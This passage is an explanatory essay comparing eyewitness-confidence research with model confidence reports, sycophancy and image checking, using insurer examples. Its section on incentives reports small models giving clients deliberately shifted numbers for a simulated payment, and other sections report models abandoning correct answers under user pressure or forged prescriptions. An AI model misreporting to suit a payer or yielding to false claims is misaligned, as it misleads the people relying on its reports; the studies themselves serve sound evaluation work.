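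Police approval gives a witness a reason to feel certain that is unrelated to how well the face matched. The first lineup alone can also raise confidence. The Association for Psychological Science explains that a witness may mistake a face's familiarity from that lineup for a memory of the crime.

Approval does damage by raising correct and mistaken witnesses to the same level of confidence. If it had made everyone in the table from Ayala and colleagues' experiment fully confident by the trial, 895 of the 989 confident identifications would be right, or about 90%. The error rate among confident witnesses would rise from 2% to almost 10%. A jury would also be unable to tell which witnesses had been sure from the start and which had been close to guessing.

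Something similar could happen in a conversation with a model. Suppose the employee replies, "Yes, that's what our assessor thought," and only then asks how sure the model is. The model then generates its confidence rating from text that includes the approval. The studies of models described below did not measure this effect, so its size is unknown. A user can avoid it by asking for the rating along with the answer. A user who forgets can ask for both again in a new session, leaving out the approval.

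### The dispute over real cases

Even if pristine conditions make confidence informative, they may not be common. Loftus and Greenspan examined a survey of 619 American police agencies from late 2011. About 84% told witnesses that the offender might not be in a photo lineup, but only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind, so at most that share could have met all five requirements. Officers documented the witness's confidence for 76% of identifications. Practice may have improved, but Wixted and Mickes wrote in 2025 that pristine conditions do not apply to most real cases.

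Mickes, Clark and Gronlund warn against treating confidence as useless whenever a requirement is missing. For example, telling witnesses that the offender might be absent makes them less likely to choose anyone but seems to have little effect on the accuracy of the choices they make. In unfair lineups, confident witnesses are still more accurate than hesitant ones, although they are less accurate than in fair lineups. Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of highly confident witnesses at about 80% in showups, where police present only the suspect.

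Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign, but object to the idea that high initial confidence outweighs everything else. They point out that contamination can come before the first test. In their example, a shop worker in hospital after being punched sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for another assault and becomes convinced that he is the attacker. A later lineup could meet all five requirements and still produce a confident mistake.

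Confidence is also a weaker indicator of accuracy in some people than in others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* reports a more realistic experiment than most, in which high confidence did not predict accuracy in children or adults.

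Wixted and colleagues argued that mistaken witnesses in DNA exonerations were generally unsure at first. Berkowitz and colleagues replied that in most of these cases nobody knows how sure the witness initially was. Of 161 trials with surviving records, 34 had witnesses who testified that they had initially been uncertain, and 64 had witnesses who had first chosen someone else or nobody. Only four of the cases had a recording of the entire identification procedure, and testimony about earlier doubts depends on the witness's memory of them.

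Wixted published a larger analysis in 2025. According to BBC Science Focus, the analysis covered more than 900 exonerations involving mistaken identifications in court, and reports of the first identification were found for 208 of them. In 18 of those, the witness confidently chose the innocent suspect. In the other 190, the witness rejected the lineup, chose a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly.

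The analysis shows that witnesses do make confident mistakes at the first test, and that many of these convictions might have been avoided if courts had paid attention to that test. But 18 out of 208 is not the error rate of confident witnesses, because the sample leaves out witnesses who were confident and right. The 208 cases may also be unusual. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that an obvious problem, such as choosing a filler, was more likely to come up at trial because the prosecution had to explain it. Ordinary confident identifications may have been mentioned less often.

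The two sides now disagree less. Wixted wrote *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) with researchers who had criticised his earlier claims. They agreed that the relationship between confidence and accuracy depends on how police selected the suspect, how and when they ran the identification test, and when they asked the witness about confidence. An identification can be strong evidence of guilt under some of those conditions, and a failure to identify the suspect can be strong evidence of innocence.

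### Where a model's number comes from

A witness's memory signal exists before anyone asks how sure the witness is, but a model generates "90%" the same way it generated the word "dented". The model computes a probability for each word it might write, but the percentage it states may not match those probabilities.

Training determines which numbers tend to follow which answers, and developers can train a model specifically to state better ones. A common method penalises each answer by (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average penalty is

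p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals the proportion of the time it is right, p. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is about 0.27 if it always states 95% confidence and 0.21 if it always states 70%.

The penalty therefore rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly, but the model can reduce the penalty without checking its work, by learning how often it gets chart questions right and stating that figure for every chart.

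### Confidence in seeing and confidence in reasoning

A wrong answer about an image may come from misreading the image or from reasoning badly about a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a separate confidence for each step. Their method combines the visual confidence v and the reasoning confidence r as

overall confidence = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

which stays close to the lower of the two. If a model is 90% confident of its reasoning but only 20% confident of what it saw, the result is about 33%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

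Training a model to state its visual confidence is difficult because most collections of questions include only the final answer, with no record of whether the model saw the picture correctly. As a substitute for that record, Xiao and colleagues hid 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the model's description changed. A large change suggests that the description depended on the image. They combined this measure with how sure the model was of each word to produce a score. In a test on 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the score ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, so the model was trained on an imperfect signal.

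The stated numbers still became much more useful. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Across 13 benchmarks, the average gap for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell from 42 percentage points to 10. Some of this came from a rise in accuracy from 52% to 73%, which narrows an overconfident model's gap even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Discrimination also improved. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the trained model gave higher confidence to the correct one about 76% of the time, compared with 52%, close to chance, before training.

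Asking for two numbers did not by itself account for the difference. A model trained to state both but rewarded only for the combined figure had an average gap of 16.4 points, compared with 16.7 for a model trained to state one. A user who asks an ordinary model to rate its perception and its reasoning separately shouldn't expect the answers to mean much.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of maths questions. The untrained model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%, while the trained model's fell from 83% to 22%. Witnesses who saw a face from 210 feet away rarely claimed to be sure of their choice, but the untrained model remained fairly confident without the images.

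### When the number ignores the reading

Good calibration does not show that a model consulted its own reading of the image before stating a number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence depended on that reading in Qwen3-VL-4B and the version trained with VL-Calibration. The models described the image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one of the first three parts with a different version and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they hardly changed.

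| Part replaced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

The untrained model's confidence usually changed when the reasoning was different. The result for descriptions also may not indicate a fault, because the image was still in the context and the model could have relied on it instead of the substituted text. The last row is harder to explain this way. Two different answers to the same maths question can't both be right, so a number that stays the same whichever answer the model has given is a doubtful measure of confidence in that answer.

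In another test, the researchers planted a single error, such as a wrong count in the description or a slip in the arithmetic. This lowered confidence by an average of about 6 percentage points in the untrained model and about 5 in the trained one. Confidence did not consistently drop after the models expressed doubt in their reasoning, with phrases like "let me recheck". In one case, the untrained model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

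These results and the improvement that Xiao and colleagues measured can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A model may have learned to state lower confidence on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without detecting when it has misread a particular picture. Its stated confidence would then help a user decide which kinds of question to check, but would give little warning of an unusual mistake on an easy question. Both studies tested small open models, mostly on mathematical problems, so the results may not hold for the leading proprietary models or for ordinary photographs.

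### Real and artificial faces

The leading models of July 2026 did better in a test closer to eyewitness work. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults at telling real photographs from AI-generated portraits. Each model judged 198 portraits and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each one, and the adults had judged portraits from the same set. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

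The study's full title adds that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but the word there refers to the balance between the two possible answers. People were almost equally accurate on real and artificial faces. Claude Fable 5 identified every artificial face but also labelled 23% of the real photographs artificial.

The newer models' stated confidence was considerably more reliable. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, stated 87.5% confidence on average but was right 58.3% of the time. Most of the June models were also barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. They were 8.5 and 9.3 points more confident, respectively, when they were right than when they were wrong.

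The differences of 8.5 and 9.3 points show that these two models didn't just state their average accuracy every time, but they could still make many mistakes with high confidence. The study doesn't show whether people are better at this, because it didn't compare their confidence from one portrait to the next. It found only that people who rated their own ability higher tended to be more accurate.

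Claude Fable 5's results also show why a user should check the accuracy of "real" and "artificial" answers separately. If half of the portraits are real, the model is right about 81% of the time when it answers "artificial", while its "real" answers were all correct in this test. The same stated confidence could therefore deserve more trust for one answer than for the other.

Witnesses who make quick identifications tend to be more accurate, but speed is of no use for judging a model's answer because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a model's response time reflects computation and the service that runs it. The models' explanations were not much help either. In 3,738 one-sentence explanations, the researchers found essentially no admissions of uncertainty or guesswork, whereas 49% of the people said they had relied partly on intuition. No one seems to have repeated the tests on models released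 since July 2026.

### Two models with the same accuracy

An insurer might test two models on 100 photographs each and find that both are right on 80 of them. Model A's stated confidence is 95% every time, while Model B's varies among three values.

| Model | Stated confidence (%) | Reports | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 60 | 57 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 14 | 70 |
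| B | 45 | 20 | 9 | 45 |

The insurer can correct Model A's overconfidence by reading every "95%" as 80%. That gives a better estimate but doesn't help find the 20 mistakes. If an employee has time to inspect 40 photographs, picking them at random will uncover about 8 mistakes and leave 12. With Model B, the employee can inspect the 40 reports with the lowest confidence, find 17 mistakes and leave only 3.

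Even this test leaves some uncertainty about Model B. Of the 60 answers it gave with 95% confidence, 57 were correct, so its true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. To learn more about the model's most confident reports, the insurer needs more of them. A larger total won't help if most of the added reports have lower stated confidence.

### Recording the number

The insurer can adapt the lineup rule by asking for confidence in the same message as the neutral question: "Is the silver car's rear door dented, undamaged or impossible to judge from this photograph? Give your confidence in that answer from 0 to 100." The employee saves the complete first reply, with the question, model version and settings, before responding. If later questions produce a different number, the employee records that too, without replacing the first.

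Each confidence figure should refer to one claim. A confidence of 90% in a long description of a car park could reflect high confidence in the silver car and low confidence in the dent. Asking for a number may also affect the answer itself, so when the insurer tests the model on photographs with known contents, it has to use the same wording as it does in practice.

Suppose it does this with 100 dented cars and 100 undamaged ones, and the model's "dented" answers divide as follows:

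| Stated confidence in "dented" | Dented cars | Undamaged cars | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 70 | 2 | 35 |
| Below 90 | 20 | 18 | 1.1 |

In this test, where half of the cars were dented, a confident report of a dent was right 97% of the time. If only one car in 20 is dented in the insurer's claims, such a report would be right only about 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio for confident reports is based on only two mistakes, so the true ratio could easily be half as large.

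The test should also include photographs as dark or blurred as the disputed one, to see whether the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. If the insurer can't run such a test, a stated confidence of 95% is not a reason to skip inspecting the car. Low confidence is worth acting on even without the test, because Wixted and Wells found that witnesses with low initial confidence had a high risk of error even when the procedure was poor. Nobody has shown that this holds for models in general, but responding to a false alarm would only take the time needed to inspect a door.

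## Cross-examining a model about its report

A user who doubts a model's report of a dented door will often challenge it, much as a lawyer cross-examines the other side's witness to expose mistakes, contradictions or a motive for lying. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". But a challenge helps someone judge a report only if it affects correct and wrong reports differently.

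### Honest witnesses under challenge

Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, point out that Wigmore was writing about telling liars from truthful witnesses. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, cites the historian John Langbein, who explained cross-examination by defence lawyers as a response to the same concern, namely fraudulent evidence and corrupt witnesses. A lawyer may catch a liar who fails to keep an invented story straight, but a witness who sincerely remembers the wrong man may never contradict that memory.

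Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, tested honest adults. Twenty-two students watched a video of a staged theft. Some then discussed it with another student who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined each of them and tried to change their answers on four points. Sixteen of the 22 changed at least one answer, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Before the cross-examination, the students who had discussed the video were less accurate than the others. This difference disappeared afterwards, but with so few witnesses, a small one would be easy to miss.

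In two larger experiments, the harm depended on the type of question. People looked at pictures of a woman stealing from a university department, answered questions about them, and then answered cross-examination-style questions a few days later. Negative questions, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", lowered accuracy, probably because people were unsure whether "yes" or "no" expressed what they remembered. Leading questions did no measurable harm in the first experiment. In the second, people answered them more accurately than simple questions, even though the leading questions always suggested a wrong answer. Answering questions soon after seeing the pictures may have protected people's memory.

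In the first of these experiments, people changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their correct ones. An answer they kept was therefore somewhat more likely to be correct, with a likelihood ratio of 0.68 ÷ 0.47, or about 1.4. Overall accuracy still fell, because people had started with about three times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

Praise makes witnesses more confident, and Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination could undo that effect. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out of a lineup. Half picked the right man and half picked someone else. The experimenter told some of them, "Good job! You got the guy." The students then testified on video, and a cross-examiner asked whether anyone had commented on their choice. Everyone who had been praised admitted it, and 92% eventually conceded that it might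 have affected their testimony.

Another 128 people watched some of the videos and judged which witnesses had picked the right man. When witnesses had received no praise, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 33% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had been praised, viewers believed 68% of the accurate ones and 57% of the mistaken ones. Watching the cross-examination as well made no significant difference, perhaps because viewers didn't know how much damage praise can do.

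This cross-examiner asked mainly about the praise, and tougher questions about the event itself might have helped more. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1979 experiment in which Gary Wells and colleagues found that an adversarial cross-examination did help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

### Five ways to push a wrong answer

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether users could push models into abandoning correct answers about images. They used five models that reason at length before answering, and 462 questions from four datasets. The datasets covered telling the time from a clock face, yes/no questions about pathology images, maths problems with figures, and tests for racial stereotypes in photographs.

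For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure, which ranged from 46% to 67% of them. They then had the user push a wrong answer in five ways: stating it flatly, presenting it as a belief, expressing strong conviction, claiming authority, or claiming that other people agreed. The user made the claim either along with the question or, as in a cross-examination, after the model had answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

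| Model | Claim with question, average | Claim with question, flat statement | Claim after first answer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17 | 31 | 24 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 60 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43 | 79 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 67 | 54 |

Grok was much less likely to abandon the correct answer under pressure if it had already given that answer, but Claude and Gemini were more likely to. A user can't assume that a model will stick to an answer because it has already given it.

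The flat statement misled models most often overall. When it came with the question, models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the user expressed strong conviction. This may be because a sentence about the user's certainty marks the claim as an opinion, while a flat statement reads like a fact about the picture. When the researchers reworded the messages, flat statements and claims of authority remained the most effective, but the order of the other three was less clear.

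Models conceded ground most often on the pathology questions. When challenged after a correct answer there, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conceded ground in its reasoning 96% of the time, and its final answers nearly always matched its reasoning. Some of this probably reflects guessing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which answers change depends on both how much a claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Claude had answered only 94 of the 150 pathology questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at even odds, about 38 of its correct answers were ones it knew and 56 were guesses, which it would have had little basis for defending. But guessing can't explain the whole 96%, because Claude must also have conceded ground on nearly all the answers it knew.

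The researchers then tested, on three of the models, whether the changed reasoning had caused the changed answers. They took questions on which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure and replaced the reasoning written under pressure with the model's own earlier, correct reasoning. They kept the image and the user's claim in place, and the model wrote only a new final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79% of cases on the maths problems but only 31% on the pathology questions. Gemini and Grok recovered almost all of their maths answers, while GPT-5.4 Mini recovered half.

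On maths problems, the user's claim seems to cause errors mainly by changing the model's reasoning. Restoring the earlier reasoning helps less on pathology questions, because those answers depend less on a series of steps. In both cases, a model's explanation for changing its answer is not an independent check on the change, because the same pressure may have shaped both. No one seems to have repeated these tests on newer models.

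### A forged prescription

Users sometimes support a challenge with a document. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four small open models 400 yes/no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user contradicted it up to ten times. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field.

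When the instructions didn't mention that the documents were fake, the models abandoned 80% of their correct answers, counting conversations with and without the prescription. The rate ranged from 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B to almost 100% for MedGemma-4B, a model trained for medical use. Across the whole study, about two-thirds of the changes came at the first contradiction.

The prescription affected the models in opposite ways. With one script, it raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned correct answers from 46% to 90%. With another, it lowered the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the scan, because it also led the model to correct more of its initial wrong answers. But on those questions, the prescription matched the model's wrong answer. A model that gave the opposite answer to the prescription would have produced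 both results without looking at the scan again.

In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as poor evidence while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. The rate was 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The forgery was crude, with placeholder names, so a convincing one might have been harder to dismiss. The researchers did not test larger or proprietary models.

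### Pleasing the user or weighing a claim

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training teaches models to please users. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers use such ratings in training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models instead treat a user's claim as evidence, as they do other information in their context, but give it too much weight.

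In October 2026, researchers gave four models multiple-choice text questions and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. Two of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

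The researchers also varied who the models expected to read the reply. The user's claim had about the same effect whether that reader was the user or only an independent grader.

These results are hard to explain if models only try to please the user. In Islam and colleagues' study, a user's conviction had a weak effect, which also counts against that explanation, since a user who is certain presumably wants agreement at least as much as one who just states an answer. But pleasing the user may still be part of the cause, because the models followed unsupported claims from the user more often than the same claims from a neutral third party. In the test with the grader, the instructions always said that only correctness would count, which may have removed any reason to please in both versions. Training on people's ratings could also produce a general habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on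 who reads the answer.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If models are only flattering users, telling them not to should help, with few side effects. If they give too much weight to claims in general, the same instruction may also make them ignore good corrections. Shapira and colleagues found the second pattern. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also accepted suggestions from trustworthy sources far less often (27% compared with 98%), even when those suggestions were right. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

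They found a similar link inside two small open models. Setting 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero made them defer less to users, but also less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. The experiments used text questions, so this tradeoff may differ for images. Still, a user who adds "don't just agree with me" may get a model that resists correct information as well as false claims.

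### When giving way is reasonable

A witness who may have misseen something should sometimes give way. Suppose a witness with a poor view is 70% sure that a car was green rather than blue. Another witness, who had a clear view and is right 90% of the time, says it was blue. The odds that it was green fall to

(0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21%. The first witness would be right to switch to "blue". But a fact-finder who has already heard the second witness learns nothing new about the car from the switch.

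For the same reason, a model's agreement with its user adds little. What the fact-finder can learn from a challenge depends on how the model treats both its correct and its wrong answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a paper on how sycophancy emerges in training, uses "regressive" for a change from a correct answer to a wrong one and "progressive" for the reverse. The value of surviving a challenge is

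likelihood ratio = share of correct reports that survive ÷ share of wrong reports that survive

If a model abandons 80% of its correct reports and 80% of its wrong ones, it keeps 20% of each, and the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = 1. In that case, whether the model abandons or keeps a report is no evidence of whether the report is correct. Islam and colleagues included only correct answers, so their figures give only the numerator of this ratio.

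Challenging a model's answer can do harm without correcting many errors. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of disagreeing from the effect of supplying an answer. When told "I think that's wrong," small open text models abandoned correct answers but corrected few wrong ones. When the user supplied an answer, the models mostly switched to it, whether it was right or wrong. Supplying an answer therefore doesn't help a fact-finder who doesn't know the correct one, because they would have to guess it first.

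### Probing instead of pressing

Pressure gives a model a reason outside the image to change its answer, such as the user's disagreement or claimed expertise. A probe asks about another detail the image should show, without hinting at the answer the user expects. A lawyer's questions often combine the two. A user can leave out the pressure and ask the probe in a fresh session. Unlike a witness on the stand, the model then can't repeat its earlier answer just to be consistent.

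Short questions can expose details that a model invented in a longer description. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, give the example of a model that described a potted plant on the floor of a living room, then answered "No" when asked whether there was a potted plant in the picture. The researchers turned details from models' descriptions into yes/no questions and checked 100 of the answers by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the percentages of correct answers were:

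| Detail in question | "No" answers correct (%) | "Yes" answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 94 | 97 |
| An attribute, such as colour or number | 80 | 82 |
| A relation, such as one object touching another | 77 | 74 |

Each percentage comes from only part of the 100 questions, so it could be off by a lot. The two models, LLaVA-v1.5 from 2023 and LLaVA-NeXT-7B from early 2024, are also old.

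A newer test suggests that the method works less well on the mistakes of stronger models. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 sentences from image descriptions, most of them written by AI models. Models, sometimes including the one that wrote the description, then saw each sentence separately and scored how well it matched the image. When LLaVA-NeXT had written the descriptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored a correct sentence higher than a wrong one about 86% of the time. When each judged its own descriptions, the figure was 70% for GPT-5 and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, where guessing would give 50%.

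Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes were hard for all the models tested to spot, not just for Gemini itself. No other model got above 62% on its descriptions. Short questions probably work best when a model has added a likely detail that it can see is absent once it has to look. They help less when the model has misread the image, because it may misread it again.

Fan and colleagues found that models can get yes/no questions wrong after answering an open question correctly. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' result, because they compared yes/no questions with long descriptions, not with open questions about one detail. A user can start with an open question and keep yes/no questions for checking particular claims.

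*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on describing images, presents a method for checking a long description. A language model splits the description into single claims, so "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three. A vision-language model then receives the image with each claim and the question "True or False?" The method keeps the claim if the probability of "True" exceeds that of "False" by a large enough margin. A user who can't see these probabilities could ask about each claim in several fresh sessions and count the answers.

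### Testing a probe on known photographs

A good probe has to change the task, for example by asking about a different visible sign of the same thing or by using a close-up. Repeating the original question in a fresh session isn't enough. Tran repeated 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row, this time in a new chat, and the model corrected none of its answers. Those were factual questions without images, but a second upright reading of Liu's grids also tended to miss the same lines as the first.

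The insurer can test a probe on photographs with known contents before relying on it. In its earlier trial with 100 dented and 100 undamaged cars, the model reported dents in 90 of the dented cars and 20 of the undamaged ones. Suppose each report also stated where on the door the dent was. The employee uploads each of the 110 photographs with a reported dent in a fresh session and asks, "Describe the surface of the car's rear door. Where, if anywhere, do its lines or reflections bend?" The report passes if the answer describes a bend in the same place. Someone who doesn't know which cars are dented should make the comparison.

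To see what pressure would do, the employee also returns to each original conversation and writes, "I don't think that's a dent." Here, the report survives if the model still says that the door is dented. The results might be:

| Follow-up | Correct reports that survive | False reports that survive | Likelihood ratio of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the same conversation | 27 of 90 | 6 of 20 | 1.0 |
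| Probe in a fresh session | 81 of 90 | 8 of 20 | 2.25 |

In this example, the probe helps separate the model's correct reports from its false ones, while the disagreement only makes the model abandon most of them. If half of the cars are dented, a report of a dent is right about 82% of the time before the probe. A report that survives the probe is right 81 times out of 89, or 91%. One that fails is right only 9 times out of 21, or 43%, so the employee should inspect the car instead of concluding that the door is undamaged.

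Because the test contains only 20 false reports, the true share that survive the probe could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which puts the likelihood ratio of surviving between about 1.5 and 4. To narrow these ranges, the insurer needs more photographs of undamaged doors that the model mistakes for dented ones, such as doors with curved reflections or deep shadows.

### When a model has an incentive to misreport

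Eyewitness research mostly assumes that witnesses are honest. The volunteers who watch staged thefts have no reason to protect the thief, so the experiments reveal little about witnesses who do. A model can resemble such witnesses when a company's instructions favour certain answers. For example, a car dealer might offer buyers an AI assistant that describes photographs of its stock, and instruct it to make the cars look good.

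*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, November 2026) tested whether such an incentive changes what models report about an image. Each picture showed a red circle above a scale from 0 to 20. The model had to tell a client, who couldn't see the picture, where the circle was, and the client would move to exactly that number. The prompt promised the model a simulated payment that was highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle. Another version replaced the picture with a written statement of the circle's true position.

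For comparison, each model also answered a neutral question about the circle's position in a fresh session with no mention of payment. The table gives percentages for the four small open models tested, each on 120 scenes.

| Model | Correct on the neutral question | Gave the paid-for wrong number, from image | Gave the paid-for wrong number, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100 | 73 | 100 |
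| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| InternVL3 2B | 68 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63 | 5 | 16 |

InternVL3 and Gemma often misread the picture, and a model that misreads the position will usually miss the number it would be paid for too, so the lower rates with images are not a sign of greater honesty. Telling the models that the client wanted the true position didn't stop the misreporting. With this sentence in the prompt, the smaller Qwen model gave the paid-for wrong number for 116 of the 120 images, up from 87 without it. When it had to write down its own reading first, it read all 120 images correctly and then gave the client the wrong number for 117 of them.

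Calling this lying for money would go too far, though a client who acts on the number is misled whatever the cause. The payment existed only as a sentence in the prompt, and the models may have treated that sentence as an instruction about what to report. When the prompt plainly told them to shift the number by three, both Qwen models did so every time. The effect of the payment also depended heavily on its wording. When the position was given in text, the smaller Qwen model gave the paid-for number between 7 and 120 times out of 120 across five versions of the sentence.

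Pressing such a model to be honest may achieve nothing, while asking the neutral question in a fresh session got the true position from both Qwen models every time. But the fresh session must also be free of the incentive. A new chat in the car dealer's app would still contain the dealer's hidden instructions, so the buyer would have to take the photograph to another service, ideally one that runs the same model under neutral instructions.

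A correct answer there shows the model can read the photograph, but it doesn't prove that the earlier wrong answer came from the incentive. The model may have misread it the first time. The experiment used simple artificial pictures and tested no large or proprietary models, so it doesn't show how often commercial assistants misreport images in this way.

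## Comparing the report with other reports and with the recording

A user can ask another observer instead of challenging a model's report. If a second model also reports that the rear door is dented, the first report seems more trustworthy, much as a jury trusts a story more when two witnesses tell it. How strongly their agreement supports the report depends on how often the two observers make mistakes in the same cases.

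Suppose each of two observers is wrong 10% of the time about whether a door is dented. If their mistakes are independent, so that one observer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If the second observer is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of cases.

| | Independent mistakes (%) | Overlapping mistakes (%) |
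|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| They disagree | 18 | 8 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 98.8 | 93.5 |

One observer alone is right 90% of the time, and two observers whose mistakes overlap are right only 93.5% of the time when they agree. Such observers also agree more often than independent observers do, so rare disagreement does not make a pair more reliable.

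If the observers err equally often on dented and undamaged doors, one report of a dent has a likelihood ratio of 9. A matching report from an independent observer multiplies this by another 9, to 81. With the overlap, the second report multiplies it by only about 1.6, to 14.

### Witnesses who talk to each other

Witnesses lose their independence when they discuss what they saw. For *Memory conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert and other psychologists showed the two members of each pair videos of the same crime filmed from different angles, so each person could see a detail that the other could not. The researchers let some pairs discuss the crime and kept others from doing so. Everyone then took a memory test alone.

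Of the people who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have got from the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 did so about as often as those aged 18 to 30. The figure isn't the chance that a witness adopts any particular detail, and the researchers had made sure the pairs had something to disagree about. But the effect is robust. *Eyewitness memory distortion following co-witness discussion* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 486 people in ten countries, which found the effect in every country.

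People in that study were especially likely to adopt a partner's wrong answer if they hadn't disputed it at the time. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 72 people who talked by video call. Arguing may protect a memory, though people who remember a detail well are probably also more willing to argue about it.

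*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012), a review for judges, describes several reasons a witness may repeat details from another witness. The witness may want to avoid a disagreement, or may trust the other person's memory more than their own. Witnesses also forget where a detail came from. In one experiment, people reviewed their own accounts to mark details they had only heard from their partner, but they wrongly attributed about half of these details to the pictures they had seen. In another experiment, warning witnesses a week after a discussion barely helped. Of those warned, 28% still reported a false detail, compared with 32% of the others.

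One of the review's examples is the investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Three employees were working in the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck, and one confidently remembered a second man. The other two at first described nobody else but later remembered him too, and the police began a costly search for a man who, the FBI now believes, did not exist. The employees admitted that they had talked to each other before investigators questioned them, so their three statements were little better evidence than one. The first witness later conceded that he might have been thinking of another customer.

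Discussion can also remove mistakes. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites studies in which pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony. A joint account may therefore be more accurate than either witness's own, but a fact-finder should still count it as one report.

A user creates the same problem by pasting one model's answer into another model's prompt and asking whether it agrees. The user can easily avoid this by giving each model only the image and the neutral question. But models can make the same mistakes without receiving each other's answers.

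### Shared mistakes without discussion

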